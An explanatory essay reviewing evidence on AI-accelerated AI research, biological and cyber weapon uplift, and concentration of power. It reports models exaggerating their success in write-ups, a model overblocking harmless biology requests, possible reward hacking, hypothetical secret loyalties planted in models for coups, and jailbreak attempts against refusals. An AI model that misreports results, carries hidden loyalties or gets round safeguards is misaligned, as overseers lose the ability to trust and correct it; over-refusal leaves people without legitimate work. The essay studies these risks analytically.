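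Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met if the company's overall progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

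### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on software and on computing power for training. Since computing power isn't growing faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding software improvements takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

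Thomas Kwa, also of METR, got a much smaller number in July by starting from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. According to Kwa (2026), each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write wordier code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If experiments are nearly as important as labour, even 2.8 times the labour would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.8.

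Some of the gap between 2.5 and 10 probably reflects real change, since Anthropic had more capable models by the autumn. Kwa also deliberately counted only help with code. But Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. If software were improving only 1.5 times as fast as before, researchers would need to be 2.25 times as fast, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. The tenfold figure is therefore much less certain than METR's estimate of the overall pace.

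Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work don't help much. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Such randomised trials have since become difficult to run. In a February update, METR (2026) explained that its newer trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

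### Whether models can do the research themselves

Research requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that judgement, which researchers call "taste", on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, with at least two per problem, and kept the best human attempt on each.

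Each model's score compares how much computing power it and an expert needed to reach the same result. A model that took 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20 would score 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

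The same experiment, however, shows no acceleration in the quality of the final result. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with fewer experiments, but their best result has improved at the old pace. Needing fewer experiments is still valuable to a company short of chips.

The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

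Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas in 540 final submissions from models and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. They found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this is not strong evidence that models can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked models to devise a training method as good as one people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

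Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in July with two case studies, which seem to be the ones in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and these researchers' standards may have differed from those of other experts. But unlike many earlier tests, the case studies were not limited to tasks on which success is easy to verify.

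Models also seem weak at choosing what to work on, which TasteVal did not measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other people. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models read the literature up to 2025 and proposed research for 2026. Their proposals matched the broad directions researchers later took, but matched the concrete methods far less well. Both tests count agreement with human researchers as success, so a model would have scored badly for a good idea that nobody shared.

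These findings conflict less than they appear to, because METR measured progress at a company where people still choose the problems and reject bad results, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI without that help. A model that can't invent a training method can still save a researcher most of a week's coding. The company may also use better models than outsiders can test. Still, the studies of unaided models suggest that people remain a bottleneck, so it would be a mistake to apply r as though AI already did all the research.

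The main disagreement is over how long the acceleration will last. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, and rightly, since the trend covers less than a year and progress could slow once it depends more on new ideas than on better tuning.

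### Less time between a warning and the next model

Even a modest acceleration gives people less time to look for problems. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in that time as they once did in twenty-one weeks. An investigation that was quick enough in 2024 may now finish after the company has already replaced the model.

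The replacement may also inherit the problem. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak leaves open whether misalignment will grow or shrink from one model to the next. If it grows, the loop affects how soon it becomes large. In the earlier example of 10 per cent growth, the twenty generations would take ten years at six months each. They would take less than four and a half years if the first took six months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

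If people need four months to find and correct a fault, they would have enough time during each of the first four generations in this example. The fifth would last slightly less than four months, so a faulty model could finish helping to build its successor before anyone corrected it. If misalignment were shrinking with each generation, shorter generations would make it shrink faster, but people would still have less time to find out whether it was shrinking or growing.

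A model could pass on a fault without any secret plan. If it writes the training data, designs the experiments and reports the results, an ordinary habit such as exaggerating success could mislead the people who decide how to train the next model. Both models in Epoch AI's October test exaggerated their success. However, Jaffe and Sherburn carefully designed their instructions and tasks to prevent reward hacking, and found none in the final submissions of the newest models they tested. That is encouraging for tasks with clear rules, but it is only weak evidence about research in which nobody has written the rules down.

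Barak treats misalignment as one quantity for simplicity, but grants that in practice it has several dimensions. A falling trend is therefore less reassuring, because developers will probably find it easiest to reduce the kinds of misalignment they can measure. A company could see fewer false reports in each generation of models while some other fault grew. Barak also warns that failures can more easily go unnoticed inside a company, where AI research happens, than in a product that millions of people use.

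AI could also speed up safety research, which is the best reason to think the loop might be manageable. If researchers could do ten months' work in one, a shorter gap between models would matter less. But METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and much of the work on alignment consists of deciding what to measure. The results from *TASTE* give some reason to fear that judgement about safety will improve later than the ability to build stronger models. Legislators and outside evaluators also work largely at human speed, which is why some proposals would require a waiting period between models.

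Eth and Davidson propose watching for early signs of a runaway loop and putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI takes over the research. Others could act on those signs only if companies shared them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included. From the public models alone, people could reasonably see one jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. Specialists had underestimated the acceleration too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

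## Weapons and dangerous discoveries that AI could bring within reach

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks could still help cause a catastrophe. It might help many more people use a known weapon, for instance by guiding them through laboratory work that only trained specialists can do now. Or it might discover a dangerous technology that nobody had thought of. Governments and companies can prepare for known weapons because experts can list them, measure how much a model helps with each one and monitor the materials, but they can't do this for a weapon that nobody has imagined.

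### Knowledge, skill and materials

An attacker needs knowledge, practical skill and materials. AI models supply knowledge more easily than the other two, so how much they help depends on which of the three the attacker lacks.

Computer attacks take little besides knowledge and skilled labour, and a model can provide both. Nuclear weapons also need fissile material (uranium or plutonium), which is very hard to get. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, once spoke of a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because of the difficulty of getting fissile material. A model that explained bomb design perfectly would not remove that obstacle.

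In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak suggests that a lack of information may be more of an obstacle to biological attacks than to chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, because many would-be biological attackers could get the materials and equipment. But a biologist also needs tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn in a laboratory from someone who already has it. Much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about whether a model can replace that training.

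The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much practical competence matters. By the mid-1990s it had over 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of that aim. Nielsen worries that AI could greatly increase the supply of what he calls "apocalyptic competence".

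### What happened when novices had AI in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on hands-on skill, from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

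The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the work, with more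 of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

The models' advice was often wrong on one of the harder tasks, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful laboratory work looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

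Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and join the steps, but an attacker in late 2026 could also have much better models than the participants did.

Results are very different when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice. These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial if models are good at the thinking but poor at teaching manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) draws roughly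 that conclusion from a wider review, though it also cites an analysis concluding that the need for hands-on skill is overrated as a barrier.

Robots could lower that barrier. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Most such equipment still belongs to organisations that can check how people use it. If it became cheap and common, a trial of novices working by hand would be a poor measure of the danger.

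### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

AI companies set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage and then use them. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose help the team would otherwise need.

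As a precaution, Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 because it isn't sure whether they have. Decisions about CB-2 have been harder. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

On September 1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. It had asked outside experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. It produced few new ideas, made order-of-magnitude errors, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged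 it. Experts often caught such mistakes, but less knowledgeable users carried them forward, which may help explain the novice trial's results.

In a less reassuring exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI and asked the teams to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and the best team with a general microbiologist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise included only five biologists, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a model can do much of what a specialist in a neighbouring field would do.

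Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. In November, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes some of the results behind that decision. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

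Mowshowitz agrees with the November verdict but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and doubts these tests would reveal it in advance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also objected that the company had narrowed the definition of CB-2 to cover only the replacement of scarce experts. The objection has some merit, because a model might help a team make a new weapon in other ways, such as by running far more attempts than any specialist could.

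Safeguards can also block legitimate research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic changed an earlier Fable to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because it had been turning away so much harmless work. Sensitive fields such as virology stayed off limits. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that a month later the company announced it had stopped scientists from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This doesn't prove that anyone intended to make a weapon, but the scientists' involvement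 shows why a trial of novices covers only part of the danger, since trained people are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### OpenAI's "critical" threshold for computer attack

In computer security, a company has now declared that a model crossed its highest threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "critical" ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

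OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out this level of ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It is the first model that the company has placed at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

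Models reached this point quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise rose from 27 to 76 per cent between August and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought another jump in April 2026. Companies still differ in what they say their own models can do. Anthropic, for example, saw no sign in September that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop new methods of attack.

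OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. When the company tested known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so stopping those depended on separate filters and account monitoring.

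### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI could favor defenders in the long run by making software more secure. Software is insecure today because companies earn money from new features, while other people often bear the losses from security flaws. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies will no longer have to choose between features and security. Barak cites TeX as evidence that complex software can be almost free of bugs. The typesetting program's author stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since.

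Many cyberattacks succeed because a hospital or city hall hasn't installed an existing patch. Such places can't afford round-the-clock security staff, but they might be able to afford AI agents to do the same job. Barak also hopes that AI will make it practical to formally verify widely used programs, which means proving mathematically that they meet their specifications. A proof is stronger than testing because it covers every possible input.

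The long-run argument is persuasive because a flaw corrected everywhere is gone for good, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. But corrections take time to reach everyone. If a model finds a flaw today and a hospital installs the correction in three months, an attacker with a similar model has three months to use it. Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders, and early evidence is consistent with that. ABC11's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that lone individuals can now create attacks that would not have been possible even a year ago. Giving defenders the strongest models first, as OpenAI did with Astra, is a sensible way to shorten this dangerous period, but nobody has yet measured whether it shortens it enough.

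Barak is less sure of the balance between attack and defence in biology, where defenders can't protect people from a virus by sending out a software update. He wants earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of DNA orders. He thinks companies will not always be able to keep dangerous biological advice from people as openly released models improve, so he treats refusals by models as a way to gain time to put these defences in place.

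DNA screening is especially useful because it works whichever AI model an attacker used. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the point at which a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. However, AI tools can design sequences that function like the dangerous ones but look quite different, so screening that relies on resemblance will miss some of them. Screening therefore does limit attackers, but people have to maintain it. The need for fissile material is a stronger limit on nuclear weapons, because better information doesn't make the material any easier to disguise or produce at home.

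### Dangerous technologies that nobody has found

In 2019, Bostrom asked whether people might invent something much worse than the weapons experts can already name. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black ball, a technology that destroys any civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing destructive acts and at governing itself.

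Nielsen restates the question as whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy way to end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Nobody knows of one. In *Which Future?* (2026), he prefers to ask *how* vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups, at much lower cost.

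A recipe for ruin could be dangerous even if everyone who had it hoped never to use it. Some sceptics reply that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Doomsday cults are rare, and most have been incompetent. But governments have built weapons whose use could start a war that destroys their own countries, because a credible threat gives them power over rivals.

AI matters to this argument because it could speed up discovery. Suppose each major discovery has a 0.1 per cent chance of being ruinous. The chance that ten discoveries are all safe is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99 per cent, so the risk is about 1 per cent. The risk rises to about 9.5 per cent for a hundred discoveries and to one half for about 700. If AI raised the pace from one discovery a year to ten, the 9.5 per cent risk would build up over a decade instead of a century.

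The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If it were a hundred times smaller, a hundred discoveries would together carry a risk of only about 0.1 per cent. The calculation also gives every discovery the same risk and leaves out defences, which AI could help discover too. If people would eventually have made the same hundred discoveries anyway, AI gives them less time to prepare for each one but does not add to the total. Nielsen thinks AI could also uncover some recipes that people would never have found without it.

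So far, models have helped design new biological systems but have not produced anything close to a recipe for ruin. Chan and colleagues describe researchers using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those genomes worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published an experiment in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked. That would be much harder, because a virus that can copy itself does not necessarily spread between people or make them ill.

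### Why an obedient system could still be dangerous

Nielsen's main claim is that a deep enough understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm, since people who can change something in one direction can very often change it in the other. Developers of gene therapies, for example, use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and they need those viruses to avoid setting off the immune system. The knowledge a model would need to design such viruses well could also be used to make a disease worse.

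Chan and colleagues mention researchers who took an AI model for finding new medicines, which had learned to avoid toxic molecules, and changed it to favor them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of molecules that might be toxic. These candidates are still a long way from a weapon, since someone would have to make and test them. But the researchers needed no new understanding of chemistry to produce the list, because the same training that helped the model avoid toxic molecules could be used to find them.

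Nielsen argues that making AI systems obedient doesn't solve the problem, because an obedient system will also obey someone who wants to do harm. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen replies that people can remove these guardrails and that some organisations, including armed forces, will want models without them. The developers of Evo 2, an openly released model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model further on such viruses and restored a modest amount of the missing ability.

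Nielsen calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system a contradiction in terms. He compares aligning one powerful system to making matches "safe". Societies control fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades rather than by redesigning matches, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures.

That goes too far. Anyone can make a match, while only a few companies can train the strongest models, and a model that refuses most dangerous requests reduces the number of people who can get help. His argument is much stronger as a claim that guardrails on the best models protect people only until others can obtain similar models without them. If nobody has built other defences by then, that protection is gone. Barak, who is far more optimistic about alignment, reaches much the same practical conclusion about biology.

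### Mirror bacteria, a danger that scientists saw in advance

Scientists can sometimes recognise that a technology is dangerous before anyone builds it. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, but natural life mostly uses only one form of each. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a copy of an ordinary bacterium with each of these molecules in the opposite form. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species extinct.

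Researchers had been working on some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. According to Nielsen, many of them then contributed to an article in *Science* explaining the danger, and publicly gave up the work. This is good evidence that experts can recognise a possible catastrophe before it happens and act against their professional interests to prevent it.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Scientists could infer the danger from biology they already understood, whereas the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 was far larger than its designers expected because of a reaction they had not anticipated. The work was also at an early stage, and scientists could give up the organism without losing the main practical benefit. Chan and colleagues explain that individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines because they are more stable, and using them does not require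 a living mirror bacterium. Scientists might find it much harder to stop if a valuable medicine depended on the dangerous step.

A voluntary halt also binds only the people who agree to it. It can work well while a project needs rare expertise, because the few people who have it can persuade one another. If AI supplied the expertise, many more people would have to hold back, including some who had never read the warning. But AI could also help scientists look for such dangers before anyone started the experiments. Whether they would use it that way and share their findings with each other depends on their institutions.

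### How far the record of adaptation can reassure

Nielsen himself thinks the best reply is that societies have always dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer and signed treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen notes that deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 over 50 years, largely because manufacturers and airlines learned from crashes.

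This record is strong, but it is strongest where harm is quick, visible and limited. An airline loses customers after a crash, and investigators can find the fault before hundreds more aircraft crash. Companies were much slower to deal with asbestos and cigarettes, whose harm took decades to appear, and with pollution that harmed other people. An engineered pandemic would be quick and visible, but the first one might kill millions, and most victims would have had no dealings with whoever made the model.

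The world has gone decades without nuclear war partly because of treaties and partly because of luck. According to Nielsen, a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange on at least two occasions.

Nielsen adds that adaptation works only if new abilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. As an example of experts failing to foresee a sudden change, he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake doesn't prove that institutions can't cope, and the treaties did come later. But they came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they depended on controlling a rare material. A recipe for ruin would by definition be cheap, so there would be no rare material to control, and its first use might be fatal, leaving no chance to respond afterward.

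Adaptation is therefore a reasonable hope for dangers that begin with small accidents, but a poor one for a technology whose first use would be catastrophic. Someone would have to find such a danger early and monitor anyone who might exploit it. Nielsen observes that surveillance has been central to safety in fields from fire prevention to nuclear power, but that it also gives the people who conduct it power over everyone they watch. He wants systems that use cryptography to detect dangerous activity without revealing everything else, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to build them well enough to protect people from both the weapons and those doing the surveillance.

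## Concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence

Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population, make arrests and collect taxes. AI could do much of that work instead. A few people might then take over a country, or most people might slowly lose their say in how their societies work. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

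Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or resign. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, which limits how badly it can treat those people's families and home towns.

In an invented example, a plot to seize power needs 100 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. If machines replace all but five officers, that chance rises to 77 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but fewer people would still be in a position to stop the plot.

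*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a person or small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one person. The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed their security tests and later joined a coup. Or a small group could keep to itself a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power until the group could take control. The plots that use robots require armed forces that run largely on AI, which no country has yet. A group with a secret model would need a lead big enough to beat everyone else combined.

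A government could do serious damage with AI that only does office work. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", named after the American tax agency. If a government told these agents to go after its political opponents, they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. They would only need to search files and open audits, so this could happen long before anyone builds a robot army. Barak adds that current laws do not cover what AI can do, such as working out who wrote an anonymous post. He also thinks legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

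Developers could try to train models to refuse such orders. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude has a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power, which Barak admires, but he thinks relying on a model's character is doomed to fail. A model in a classified facility may have no way of telling whether an order is part of a power grab, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces will also want models that refuse fewer orders. Barak thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil liberties, but he does not want an AI making that kind of decision.

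This is a strong argument against letting models leak secrets, but a weaker one against letting them refuse, which takes much less independence. Still, whoever controls a model can usually retrain it, so a refusal may not last. Barak would rather use AI to monitor the government. Nobody could hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in documents, and people could let the monitor read secret files and then erase its memory. But a government planning to abuse its power would have good reason to keep the monitor out, so courts and legislators would need the authority to require it.

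### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people could slowly lose influence without anyone plotting it, which they call gradual disempowerment. People deliberately influence economies, cultures and states, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people to function. That dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

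In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, which then have to do the same. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, people moved to other work, but AI might be able to do that work too. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire.

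Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people make fewer and fewer of the decisions, though dividends or government payments may leave them better off than ever. If household spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, households' share of the economy would fall from 70 to 14 per cent, and the rest might go to building and running more computers. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs. This could happen to the same households if AI-run companies outbid them for land and electricity, even if they had twice as much of most other goods.

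Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people it harmed were gone.

A small early example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode did little harm, and Sydney spread because people found it interesting enough to share. This shows that a pattern can persist from one model to another, but not that culture can continue without a human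 audience.

Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and give them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they need everyone else less. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway has stayed a democracy through decades of oil wealth. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and a state run largely by AI might not.

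### Why a loss in one area weakens people elsewhere

If AI takes most jobs, voters might respond by electing a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money and would no longer be its main source of revenue. A later government could threaten to cut the payments of people who protest, and they couldn't threaten to stop paying taxes in return.

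Other remedies have the same drawback. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government helps less if AI-written material has shaped what they want. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking.

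Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden." That is a good reason to think about how a remedy works, but it doesn't show that remedies fail. A fund that citizens own outright would leave them less dependent than a payment that ministers can cut. But ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

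### How smaller disruptions could end in collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen while the economy boomed and every institution kept working. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different path, on which institutions break down. She calls an existential risk "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI system. An "accumulative" risk comes from a series of less severe disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

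Some invented numbers illustrate how such a threshold might work. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each year, fraud, hacking and distrust reduce that capacity by 5, and repairs restore 4. After thirty years the capacity is 70, and a shock of size 75, which the society would have survived at the start, now brings it down. The loss in each year was too small to cause alarm. Restoring 5 a year instead of 4 would have prevented the decline.

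Kasirzadeh illustrates her idea with a scenario set in 2035, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos have become almost impossible to tell from real ones. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, governments watch everyone, and AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust their governments or the news, so they don't help restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

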